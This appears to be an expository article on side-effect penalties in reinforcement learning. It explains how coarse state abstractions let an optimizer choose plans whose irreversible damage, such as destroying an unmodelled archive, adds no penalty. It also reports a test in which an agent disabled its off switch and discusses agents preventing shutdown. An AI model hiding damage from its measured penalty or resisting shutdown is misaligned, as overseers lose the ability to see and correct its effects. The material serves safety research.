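# Optimizers that exploit gaps between abstract and concrete states to hide irreversible effects

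## How side-effect penalties measure irreversible change

Designers subtract a side-effect penalty from an artificial agent's reward when its actions alter its surroundings, so that the agent does its task with as little collateral change as possible. The best-known penalties measure lost options, reducing the reward when the agent's actions make other states of the world harder or impossible to reach.

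To compute a side-effect penalty, a program needs a description of the world's possible states, and every practical description leaves things out. An irreversible change in something the description omits may not increase the penalty. A program that searches hard for the best-scoring plan can then choose one that causes this kind of damage. The plan "hides" the damage only in the sense that the score leaves it out, and the program need not intend to conceal anything.

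### States, policies and planners

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel from a house's front door to the kitchen. A vase stands in the hallway on the shortest route, and going around it takes two extra steps.

The standard mathematical model for a problem like this is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a dissertation on how agents can use simplified models of their environment, defines an MDP by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor γ that makes early reward worth more than late reward, and a probability for each starting state. For the robot, a state could list which square it occupies, whether it still carries the parcel, and whether the vase is intact. The robot can step in any of four directions or stand still.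 The reward might be 50 points for the delivery and −1 for every step.

In a Markov model, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on earlier history. If a vase got a hairline crack yesterday and will fall apart at the next touch, the model's state has to include the crack. The designer's choice of what to include in the state therefore matters a great deal.

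A policy is a rule that assigns an action (or probabilities over actions) to every state. A planner takes a complete model and returns the actions with the highest expected total discounted reward. A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize the same total, but has to learn from experience what its actions do and what reward they bring. Both rank courses of action by this total. If the hallway route scores two points higher and the reward function has no term for vases, the robot takes that route and breaks the vase.

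### Reward minus penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which made this a standard research problem, uses nearly the same case of a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can attach a negative reward to breaking it, but that penalty doesn't cover the furniture, the cat, or anything else nobody thought of.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the true reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task. Designers tend to think the task part through, because the task is why they build the agent. The environmental part is harder to specify fully, because it has to cover everything else that could happen, including everything that should stay as it is. A general penalty on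 change is a coarse substitute for the environmental part. It is partly justified because people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large unrequested change is more likely to make things worse than better.

The common form of the penalty comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, work done at the AI company DeepMind. At each time step the agent receives

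$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s. The baseline state s′ represents how things would or should have been. The deviation measure d is how far the actual state falls short of the baseline or differs from it. The penalty weight β sets how much d counts against the task reward.

Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an omelette to explain why they subtract a penalty for irreversible acts instead of forbidding them. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a strict ban would rule it out however much the cook wanted one. A weighted penalty can let the agent break eggs for an omelette but still deter it from breaking a vase to take a shortcut. Suppose that the agent is penalized once per change, that breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 0.5, and that the shortcut gains two points. The detour is then the better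 plan for any penalty weight β above 4. If the omelette gains 50 points and breaking the eggs also counts as 0.5, making it remains worthwhile for any β below 100.

Researchers have mostly used three baselines, and each has a characteristic fault:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. In a world where other things move, it gives the agent a reason to stop them, for instance by taking a dish off the belt of a sushi restaurant before a customer can eat it.
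- The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing all along. An agent that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then put the vase back, because without the agent the vase would have broken.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Each effect counts once, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back, but the designer must simulate both branches forward to catch a vase that will break only some steps later.

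Doing nothing can also cause harm. As Lindner and colleagues point out, a car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash, and a penalty with that baseline tolerates anything no worse than the crash. So the baseline should not be read as a standard of good conduct. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same point in its survey of reference values, where it explains that the side-effects literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well the agent performs.

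### Reachability and its relatives

The deviation measure carries the idea of irreversibility. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. The maximum means that the agent gets credit for the best route available. If the robot can certainly get from x to y in ten steps and γ_r is 0.99, reachability is about 0.90. If no policy ever arrives, N is infinite and reachability is 0. With γ_r set to exactly 1, the formula reduces to the probability of ever arriving under the best policy, and a slow way back counts as much as a quick one.

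The obvious way to turn this into a penalty is to ask how hard it is to get back to the baseline. That gives the unreachability measure:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;s'_t)$$

A penalty based on whether the agent can return to the baseline state reaches its maximum after one irreversible change. When the robot breaks one vase, no policy leads back to the baseline, so reachability drops to 0 and the penalty rises to its maximum of 1. Breaking ninety-nine more vases leaves the penalty at 1. If an agent cannot avoid some irreversible act, the penalty therefore gives it no reason to avoid others.

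Relative reachability repairs this by looking at every state and not only at the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\ 0\big)$$

For each state s in the set S, the formula takes the reachability of s from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the agent's current state. It replaces negative differences, which are gains in reachability, with 0 and then averages over all states. Because the formula truncates each state's difference separately, an agent cannot offset breaking a vase by unlocking a door somewhere else.

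A worked example in the same paper has two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four states are reachable from "both intact". After the agent breaks the first vase, only two remain reachable (the current state and "both broken"), so the penalty with undiscounted reachability is 2/4. If the agent breaks both vases, only one state remains reachable and the penalty is 3/4. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases.

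If the state consists only of n vases, breaking k of them leaves a fraction 1/2^k of the states reachable, so the penalty is 1 − 1/2^k. Breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one, as intended, but the first vase adds a half, the second a quarter, and the tenth less than a thousandth. Weighting all states equally therefore doesn't give each vase equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value being able to reach them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

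Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the reachability of states with the ability to earn rewards. Their attainable utility measure uses a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. In the notation of the reachability paper it is

$$d_{AU}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

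where V_r(s) is the largest discounted total of reward r that the agent could collect starting from s. If the set contains one function per state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the result is close to relative reachability, except that the agent now pays for gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted it that way because of the off switch. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down, and prevents them, has more options than it would have had, and a measure that counts only losses lets this pass for free. The auxiliary rewards also turned out to need very little design. In a test with randomly generated functions, five were enough to produce careful behavior.

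*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) introduced the future-tasks measure, which rewards the agent for being able to reach a randomly drawn goal state later. This ability counts only to the extent that the agent would also have had it from the baseline. In deterministic worlds, the measure creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

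### The Box experiments

Early tests of side-effect penalties took place in gridworlds, which are grids on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The main test for irreversibility was Box, which Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) modeled on the puzzle game Sokoban in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. The agent earns 50 points at the goal and loses one point per step. The quickest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, and the agent can still push it back from there. Leike and colleagues also scored each run with a performance function that the agent never observes, which equals the reward minus 5 if the box ends up against a wall, or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner. The quickest route scores 45 on the reward and 35 on the performance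 function, while the longer route scores 43 on both.

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent in Box with each combination of baseline and deviation measure and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They rescaled performance so that the safe route scored 1 and the corner scored 0. The agent scored 0 with no penalty. Under all three baselines, it also scored 0 with unreachability but came close to 1 with relative reachability or attainable utility.

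The unreachability penalty fails in Box because pushing the box right is also, strictly speaking, irreversible. The agent can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so the exact starting state never recurs. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one, which pushes the box into a corner. Relative reachability distinguishes the routes because cornering the box makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

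The way the researchers chose the penalty weight β weakens the result a little. For each penalty, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on the hidden performance function, which a designer in the field would not have. The experiment shows that a good weight exists for relative reachability and that none of the weights tried works for unreachability, but it doesn't show how to find the good weight without the hidden function. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used a fairer rule, choosing the largest β that still let the agent finish its task. With that rule, the exact future-tasks agent caused no side effects in Box, while an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state caused one per episode.

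Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility and relative reachability on their own version of the pushing puzzle, and both kept the crate out of the corner. Relative reachability failed two of their four other tests. In one, the agent disabled its off switch, and in the other, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. The researchers attributed both failures to the inaction baseline and the losses-only formula, and expected relative reachability to pass if those two choices were changed.

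Much more capable systems still take the shortcut when reward is their only feedback. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, a written description of the Box puzzle and let them reflect on their scores between rounds. The median run of each model put the box in the corner. When Gallego added a bare warning after each dangerous step, the median run of each model found the detour. The study is evidence that an agent needs some signal besides task reward, but it does not test any of the penalties above, because the warnings came from the hidden performance function, not from a reachability calculation.

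### From full states to grouped states

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, divide the problem of limiting an agent's impact into three parts: a default world for comparison, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what an action will do. The gridworld experiments tested the first two, but the third took almost no work. A state in Box records only the positions of the agent and the box, and the agent observed both. Krakovna and colleagues supplied a perfect simulator for the outcomes of doing nothing, and they used the moves the agent had tried to build up a table of reachability between all pairs of states.

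Computing these penalties exactly becomes impractical in larger worlds. A description with 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion states and more than 10^18 pairs of states. In the 2020 experiments, the exact future-tasks method ran out of memory on a Sokoban board with three boxes and three coins. Only a neural-network approximation could run there, and it caused about one side effect per episode. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the attainable-utility penalty to a larger game of living cell patterns, where the agent sees only the 25-by-25 window of cells around it.

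Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds, and they propose computing it over a set of representative states. They also give a variant in which the agent earns partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target, according to some distance between states. Unlike the gridworlds, the first proposal requires someone to choose which states can represent the others, and the second requires someone to choose which differences between states add to the distance. If the distance between two different states is 0, the variant treats them as the same state. Attainable utility also requires someone to decide which differences the states represent, because an auxiliary reward function assigns values to states and can't value two things differently if the description has only one state for both.

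Planners in general face the same pressure. As *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains, the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and grouping similar states together has long been a main way to keep the computation manageable. The formal device is an abstraction map, usually written φ. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a function from the original set of states to another, usually smaller, set:

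$$\phi : S \rightarrow S_\phi$$

Each member of S is a concrete state. φ maps it to an abstract state, which represents all the concrete states that φ maps there. "Concrete" here means only that the state belongs to the most detailed model under discussion, which also leaves out details.

A map from concrete to abstract states can lose information in two ways. The designer may merge states by any rule, which can keep a variable but make it coarser. For example, rounding a continuous quantity up to the next whole number merges all the values in between, and a delivery robot's planner might treat all hallway squares as one place or all battery levels under 20 percent as "low". The designer may also omit a variable altogether, so that states are grouped together whenever they agree on the remaining features. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey that first appeared in 1999, notes that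 AI researchers have favored this second method. Suppose the robot's house has 20 squares, the parcel is either carried or delivered, and the vase is either intact or broken. There are then 80 concrete states and 6,400 pairs of states. Omitting the vase leaves 40 abstract states and 1,600 pairs, a quarter of the work.

Omitting a variable that the detailed model contains is one kind of merging, so anyone with both models can list the states that φ merges. They can't make this list if no available model contains the variable. For example, if the 80-state model also leaves out the hairline crack in the vase, comparing it with the 40-state model won't reveal the crack.

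Some penalties deliberately group states as part of their definition. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposed describing the world by billions of chosen variables and comparing their expected values with those in a world where nobody had ever switched the AI on. The comparison requires coarse groups because an exact world either contains the running AI or does not, so it has probability 0 under one of the two conditions. Leike and colleagues warned that penalties based on the distance between states are likely to depend on the choice of variables. What a state description should contain is also disputed.

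The robot's designers compute relative reachability over the same 40 abstract states that its planner uses. The penalty formula and its weight β are unchanged, but the hallway vase now belongs to the same abstract state whether it is whole or broken, so breaking it adds no penalty.

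## How an irreversible change can score as no change

A grouped model can fail because it omits a variable, as the 40-state model omits the vase. It can also record a change but include a way to undo it that isn't available to the robot. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, lists both faults among the reasons why people who set goals for a planner fail to rule out damage. The model may lack the vocabulary to represent a side effect, in which case nobody can directly make avoiding it part of the goal. The model's dynamics may also wrongly show the side effect as impossible, so that a person can ask the planner to avoid the damage and still get a plan that causes it.

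The penalty gap is a plan's penalty in the concrete model minus its penalty in the abstract model, and it measures the size of either error. A plan has a hidden irreversible effect if it makes a change that nothing can undo in the concrete model and that adds nothing to the abstract penalty.

### A missing variable

Suppose a robot has to get from room A to room B and can go back. On the way it may pass a box, which is clean or scratched, and an archive, which is intact or destroyed. Nothing can remove a scratch or restore a destroyed archive. Two locations, two box conditions and two archive conditions make eight concrete states.

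The robot can choose among three routes. One earns 9 points and scratches the box, one earns 8 and destroys the archive, and one earns 6 and harms nothing. These rewards stay the same whatever condition the box and the archive are in, and the robot can always return by the harmless route.

Suppose the penalty is relative reachability without discounting, applied once at the end of the trip, with doing nothing as the baseline. A robot that stays in A can still reach all eight states, because it could scratch the box or destroy the archive later. Once it has scratched the box, it can no longer reach the four states with a clean box, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Destroying the archive also puts four states out of reach, so it gets the same penalty, while the harmless route gets 0.

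The box route therefore scores 9 − 0.5β, the archive route 8 − 0.5β and the harmless route 6. The archive route is always one point below the box route, so it never scores highest. The harmless route scores highest once β exceeds 6.

Now the designer drops the archive variable, which leaves four abstract states. Scratching the box makes two of them unreachable, so the penalty is still 0.5. If the robot destroys the archive, its abstract state is "at B, box clean". All four states are reachable from there, so the penalty is 0.

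| Route | Reward | Penalty over 8 concrete states | Penalty over 4 abstract states | Penalty gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches the box | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Destroys the archive | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harms nothing | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are now 9 − 0.5β for scratching the box, 8 for destroying the archive and 6 for the harmless route. Once β exceeds 2, the planner switches from scratching the box to destroying the archive. No value of β makes it take the harmless route, because destroying the archive has a penalty of 0 and earns two points more.

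With β at 0 the robot scratches the box, which the model tracks, and with β at 3 it destroys the archive, which the model omits. The side effect in the eight-state model is 0.5 in both cases, so the penalty makes the robot give up one point of reward and do just as much irreversible damage. The side effect measured on the four tracked states falls from 0.5 to 0, so anyone who checks only those states will think the penalty is working. If people care more about the archive than about the box, the penalty has made things worse.

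Giving some states more weight, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, doesn't help here because the penalty is a sum with one term for each abstract state, and every term is 0 on the archive route.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar case in which tuning the penalty weight fails. An AI system runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some waste is toxic and some, such as oxygen, is harmless. A penalty based only on mass can favor a reaction that releases a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that releases more waste but harms nobody. A large enough weight at least stops production altogether. In the archive example, no weight would discourage the harmful route, because its penalty is exactly 0.

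Tracking a great many variables may still miss a contained irreversible change. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* argues that each added variable should make it rapidly harder for an AI to find an unintended high-impact plan, because the plan would have to satisfy all the constraints at once. This depends on the plan disturbing most of the variables, which is a reasonable assumption for a plan that covers a continent in factories. Destroying an archive, however, might alter one variable in a billion, or none if nobody thought to include archives.

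Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, define negative side effects as undesired, unmodeled effects of an agent's actions. In their main example, an agent pushes a box across a room as fast as it can. Its model contains everything relevant to speed but not the effect of pushing a box over a rug, so the agent dirties the rug. They object that existing penalties, including relative reachability and attainable utility, assume some prior knowledge of what causes side effects and when they occur.

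The objection is right that the state description must distinguish damaged states from undamaged ones, but a designer doesn't have to list the damage in advance. Relative reachability penalizes scratching the box even though nobody specified that scratches matter, as long as the state description distinguishes a scratched box from a clean one. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose, among other remedies, learning a penalty from feedback such as a person's corrections. This could work even without an archive variable, because the model records the robot's route and the learned penalty could apply to that route, but someone would still have to notice that the archive was gone.

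The usual tests of a good abstraction do not detect this problem either. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied four ways of merging similar states and bounded how much reward an agent can lose by planning with the merged model. Each bound shrinks to 0 as the merged states become exactly alike in the relevant respect. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, call an abstraction exact if merged states earn the same rewards and lead to the same abstract states with the same probabilities. The four-state model passes this test even though it omits the archive, because the robot's location and the box behave the same way whether or not the archive exists.

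Some methods drop such variables on purpose. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) builds abstractions around a single property. Its running example is an electric taxi that must not run out of battery. Whether a passenger is on board doesn't affect that, so the grouping ignores the passenger. This is sensible if only the battery matters, but if a designer reused the same groups for a side-effect penalty, the penalty would ignore anything that happened to the passenger.

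The agent may not discover the omission from its own experience. When the robot takes the archive route, the four-state model predicts "at B, box clean", and the robot observes exactly that. Kandemir and Çelikok prove a related result about agents that learn their own groupings and score each one by how well it predicts its own labels. A grouping that merges states with different best actions can score well, and the agent never collects data that refute it while using it.

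### A way back that exists only in the model

Suppose next that the robot is in a corridor, Y, with two side rooms. The door of room x1 opens from both sides, but the door of room x2 locks behind the robot, which cannot reopen it. The abstract model merges the two rooms into one state, X, "in a side room".

A planner that works with X needs a probability that the action "leave" takes the robot from X to Y. Abel and colleagues give the standard rule, which averages over the merged states:

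$$T_\phi(X, a, Y) = \sum_{x \in X} \omega(x)\, T(x, a, Y)$$

Here T(x, a, Y) is the probability that action a leads from x to Y, and the weights ω(x) are any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Leaving succeeds with probability 1 from x1 and 0 from x2, so equal weights give a probability of one half.

If a try fails, the abstract model puts the robot back in X, where the next try again has a one-half chance of success. In the model, the probability of getting out within n tries is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, and the expected number of tries is two. But a robot in x2 can never get out.

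This mistake also makes the penalty wrong. The robot can reach both abstract states from the corridor, and according to the abstract model it can still reach both after entering x2, so the penalty is 0. In the concrete model, the robot can reach x1, x2 and Y from the corridor, but only x2 after entering x2. The true penalty and the penalty gap are therefore both 2/3. The two doors also look identical to the planner, which will choose the one that locks if that room offers slightly more reward.

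The abstract model is wrong because it in effect draws a new room before every try, while the real robot stays where it is. One failed attempt proves that the robot is in x2, but the abstract state doesn't record failed attempts. Pollack and Steimle (2024), in *The Implications of State Aggregation in Deteriorating Markov Decision Processes*, note that merging states generally destroys the Markov property, so a planner that relies on that property can miscalculate.

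Different weights don't remove the error. If x1 has any positive weight w, the chance of escape within n tries is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ, which also approaches 1 as n grows. Discounting helps a little. With a discount factor of 0.99 and equal weights, the reachability of the corridor from X is about 0.98, so the penalty would be almost zero. With a weight of 0.01 on x1, reachability drops to about 0.50. The planner is then penalized for the robot's entering the room, but the penalty reflects an expected delay of 100 tries, not the missing exit.

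Schmidt and colleagues give a similar counterexample. In their concrete model, the best policy reaches a target state with probability 0.6. Merging two of the other states and averaging lowers this to 0.5. Adding a third state to the group raises it to 1, because the policy can now repeat one action forever. The target state is never merged, so the error doesn't come from counting other states as success. The example also shows that averaging can err in either direction. If an abstract model understates the chance of recovery, the penalty gap is negative and the planner avoids changes it could have undone.

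Schmidt and colleagues found that, on standard benchmarks, averaged models often yielded near-optimal policies but sometimes yielded badly wrong ones, and nothing in the averaged model indicated which. They measured the chance of reaching or avoiding given targets, not a side-effect penalty. Their result suggests that false recovery routes need not be common, but that a designer can't tell from the averaged model alone whether it contains one.

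A false route is easier to detect than a missing variable. Kandemir and Çelikok measure how differently merged states behave by adding up the differences in their probabilities of leading to each abstract state. This measure is 0 for the merged archive states and 2, its maximum, for the two side rooms. Ten failures in a row are also evidence against the false route, since they have a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the abstract model, but by then the robot is already locked in.

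### Gradual loss inside one group

A coarse variable can hide damage even when it concerns the right thing. Suppose there are ten copies of the archive, and the robot can delete copies but not make new ones. Each deletion frees storage worth one point. There are eleven possible states, from 0 to 10 copies, and each deletion makes one more unreachable. Deleting j copies therefore has a penalty of j/11, and the robot deletes none if β is above 11.

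Now suppose the penalty distinguishes only "copies exist" from "no copies", while the planner still tracks the exact number. The first nine deletions leave the robot in "copies exist" and add no penalty. The tenth adds 0.5, because the robot can no longer reach "copies exist", one of the two abstract states. For any β above 2, the planner deletes exactly nine copies, with a penalty gap of 9/11, or about 0.82.

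The coarse penalty protects one copy but assigns no value to the spares. If a disk failure later destroys the last copy, the stepwise baseline adds no penalty for that loss either, because the disk would have failed whether or not the robot acted at that moment.

The result changes if the planner also works only with the two abstract states. Equal weights then give each deletion a one-in-ten chance of removing the last copy, so its expected penalty is 0.05. With β at 10, each deletion adds one point and subtracts an expected half point, so the planner keeps deleting. It assigns the same one-in-ten chance to the tenth deletion, which is certain to remove the last copy. At the same β, a planner that tracked the exact number of copies would have stopped at one.

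Models of wear and disease often have this structure. Pollack and Steimle model chronic disease and equipment failure as ordered levels of deterioration and merge neighboring levels into superstates. A policy computed on superstates must take the same action at every level within one. In their simulation, condition runs from 100 down to 0, and the best policy intervenes at level 24 or below. If levels 21 to 30 form one superstate, a superstate policy cannot start intervening at 24, and a fall from 30 to 21 registers as no change.

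Their study also explains why careful modelers merge levels anyway. They must estimate transition probabilities from data, and a fine-grained model spreads the same observations over many more states. Pollack and Steimle found that finer models had more potential to improve the policy, but coarser ones were preferable when data were scarce. Irreversible losses are often rare, so there may be little data on the transitions that matter most for a penalty.

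### Outcomes left out of the planning model

Planners also save work by keeping every state but ignoring some of each action's possible outcomes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019) examine these reduced models in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*. A reduced model might, for example, keep only the most likely outcome of each action. If another outcome occurs, the agent has no action ready and must stop to make a new plan.

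In some states stopping to plan is dangerous. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein define the negative side effects of a reduced model M′ as

$$NSE(M') = \{\, s' \mid T(s,a,s') > 0,\ D(s') = \text{true},\ s' \notin \theta'(s,a) \,\}$$

T is the full model's transition function, θ′(s, a) contains the outcomes that the reduced model keeps for action a in state s, and D marks the states in which a person has said that replanning is risky. The set therefore contains every state marked by D that can follow an action in the full model but that the reduced model omits from that action's outcomes.

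Their example is a robot on a sidewalk. The robot slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. A planner that ignores sliding rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so both speeds look perfectly safe and the faster one looks better. If these are the chances for a single trip, a robot that makes ten fast trips has a 65 percent chance of sliding at least once, compared with 18 percent for ten slow ones. If a slide wrecks the robot, a reachability penalty computed in the reduced model misses this loss entirely. Dropping outcomes can also create a false recovery route, because a return trip that sometimes fails will look certain to succeed.

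Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared three planners on 16 problems in electric-car charging, racing and sailing. The first considered only the most likely outcome of each action. The average number of risky states it reached without an action to take ranged from about 10 to 53 per problem. The second considered two outcomes. The third used the full model wherever sampled runs had at least a 25 percent chance of reaching a risky state, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. The third planner had or tied for the fewest side effects on 14 of the 16 problems. Its costs were within about 17 percent of the optimum, and it planned faster than was possible with the full model throughout.

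More detail didn't always help. On one sailing problem, keeping two outcomes instead of one raised the average number of side effects from about 10 to 33. The detail needed to cover the risky states, and the mixed planner relied on people to describe those states beforehand. The experiment therefore shows how to apply limited detail to known dangers, but it offers little evidence about how to find dangers that nobody has described.

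### Where the abstraction enters the penalty

Relative reachability and attainable utility belong to one family of measures, as Naiff and Goel point out. Krakovna and colleagues write the general form as

$$d(s; s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

Each x is a possible goal for the agent, either a state to reach or an auxiliary reward to earn. V_x(s) is how well the agent could achieve x starting from s. The function f converts the difference in V_x from the baseline into a penalty, and w_x is the weight on x.

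An abstraction can enter this formula through the states compared, if each x is a group of states; through the auxiliary rewards, if they depend only on tracked variables; or through the dynamics used to calculate V_x. If a designer uses concrete dynamics with abstract goals, the penalty behaves differently from one that is abstract throughout.

To see the difference, suppose instead that the archive holds the code for the door from B back to A. A robot that destroys the archive is stuck in B, and it can't scratch the box there because scratching happens only on the way from A. The table gives the relative reachability penalty for this case, for the original archive and for the room that locks.

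| States compared | Dynamics | Archive destroyed | Archive with door code destroyed | Robot enters the locking room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Concrete | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.67 |
| Abstract | Concrete | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Abstract | Abstract, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With concrete dynamics, the false recovery route disappears even though the states compared are still abstract. The planner calculates that a robot in the locking room will never reach the corridor, and that a robot without the door code can reach only its current state among the four tracked states. The resulting penalty of 0.75 is larger than the concrete penalty because the two calculations average over different numbers of states. A small difference between the penalties, in either direction, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anything is missing.

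Abstract dynamics create another false recovery route in the door-code case. The model averages over states where the archive exists and states where it doesn't, so it assigns the robot a one-half chance of opening the door on each try and predicts that the robot will eventually get back to A.

Neither choice of dynamics produces a penalty for the original archive. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on location and the box, a hidden change is penalized only when it alters what the robot can still achieve with those two features. Adding more such rewards doesn't help, because even a million random functions of location and the box would all give the archive a value of 0. Lindner and colleagues consider it an open problem to design value functions that reflect the designer's wishes over the complete state space.

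Even when the planner penalizes destroying the archive, the 0.75 penalty measures only the effect of being stuck in B, not the loss of the archive's contents. If someone writes the door code on the wall, the penalty returns to 0, although everything else in the archive is still permanently lost.

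## Which hidden changes count as losses

In the archive example, the destruction is a loss only because somebody wants the archive. If it held only duplicate parking receipts, destroying it would be just as permanent, but nobody would lose anything and a penalty of 0 would be correct. Every workable abstraction ignores some permanent changes, so its designer needs a way to decide which ones it may ignore.

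### Why the description can't record everything

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein point out that everything an AI does or doesn't do has some physical effect, and that the differences compound with time. They therefore aim for "no important impact". They write that it matters little if the atoms that make up the US president end up slightly to the left of where they would have been. They also don't want to count large effects that nobody could predict. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, the voter picks Alice over Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins. They would still call the breakfast low impact, because many trivial events could have swung such a close election.

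A reachability penalty also fails if its states record too much. Suppose they record whether the hallway vase is whole and whether each of many dust specks is still where it was this morning. The robot can disturb the specks one at a time but can't put any of them back, so the penalty for k permanent changes is 1 − 1/2^k, as it was for a row of vases. If either route to the kitchen disturbs ten specks, the penalty is about 0.9990 for the detour and about 0.9995 for the shortcut, which also breaks the vase. Since the shortcut earns two points more, the robot prefers the detour only if the penalty weight β exceeds 4,096. But delivering the parcel earns at most 50 points, so the robot stays at the front door once β reaches 51, and no value of β gets the parcel delivered with the vase intact.

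### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) describes a robot whose fastest route runs through a shallow pool. A bucket at the front of the pool holds water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot can save time by kicking the bucket into the pool as it runs, which raises the question of whether anyone can undo the change.

In Armstrong's example, if the bucket holds ordinary water, people care only about the quantity, and the robot can undo the kick by dipping the bucket back into the pool. If somebody balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring that balance takes a lot of difficult work. If the water was the last bath of a beloved husband who has since died, people may care about those exact molecules, which nobody can restore.

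Each answer corresponds to a different abstraction map. The properties of the bucket and the pool don't determine which map is right, but the penalty depends on the map. If the states are "full" and "empty", both remain reachable after the kick, so the relative reachability penalty is 0. If the states are "full with the original salts", "full with pool water" and "empty", and the robot can't rebalance salts, the first can no longer be reached and the penalty is 1/3.

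Armstrong concludes that any measure of irreversibility must include some information about human preferences. Alexander Turner, who had proposed the attainable utility measure, objected in the comments that the robot could walk around the bucket. Kicking it would disturb most auxiliary goals, he argued, and leaving it alone carries no real risk. Armstrong agreed about this one bucket but not in general. Nearly every action is a large and permanent loss according to some possible utility function, so a robot that avoided all such losses would do nothing. The robot should sometimes kick the bucket, and only human preferences determine when.

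Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the relative reachability paper, replied that the penalty weight, β, already handles part of this. If the robot has to put out a fire at the far end of the pool, the designer can set β low and the robot will run straight through. Armstrong agreed. But β scales every penalty equally, so it can't give a widow's keepsake more weight than ordinary water.

Armstrong says "some but not all" preferences because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. To penalize the loss of the archive, a measure would need to include the fact that the archive's survival matters to somebody, but not the owner's politics or how the owner would weigh the archive against a holiday. That is much less than a full account of human values, but a model with no variable for the archive can't represent it.

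*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* contains an early attempt to get by with partial knowledge. One of its proposed penalties is

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\ \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S} \cup \neg X)\big|$$

X is the event that somebody switched the AI on, 𝓕 is a large set of facts about the world, and 𝓤 is a set of utility functions broad enough that it probably contains the ones people actually have. The designer doesn't have to know which those are. Because the formula takes the largest difference, a single function that values the archive produces the full penalty, even in a set of a million. Attainable utility takes an average, so the same function would get only a millionth of the weight. The maximum has the same drawback that Armstrong later raised about the bucket. As the set grows, it comes to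 include, for every useful action, some function that counts that action as a loss.

### Turner's answer: lost ability to reach goals

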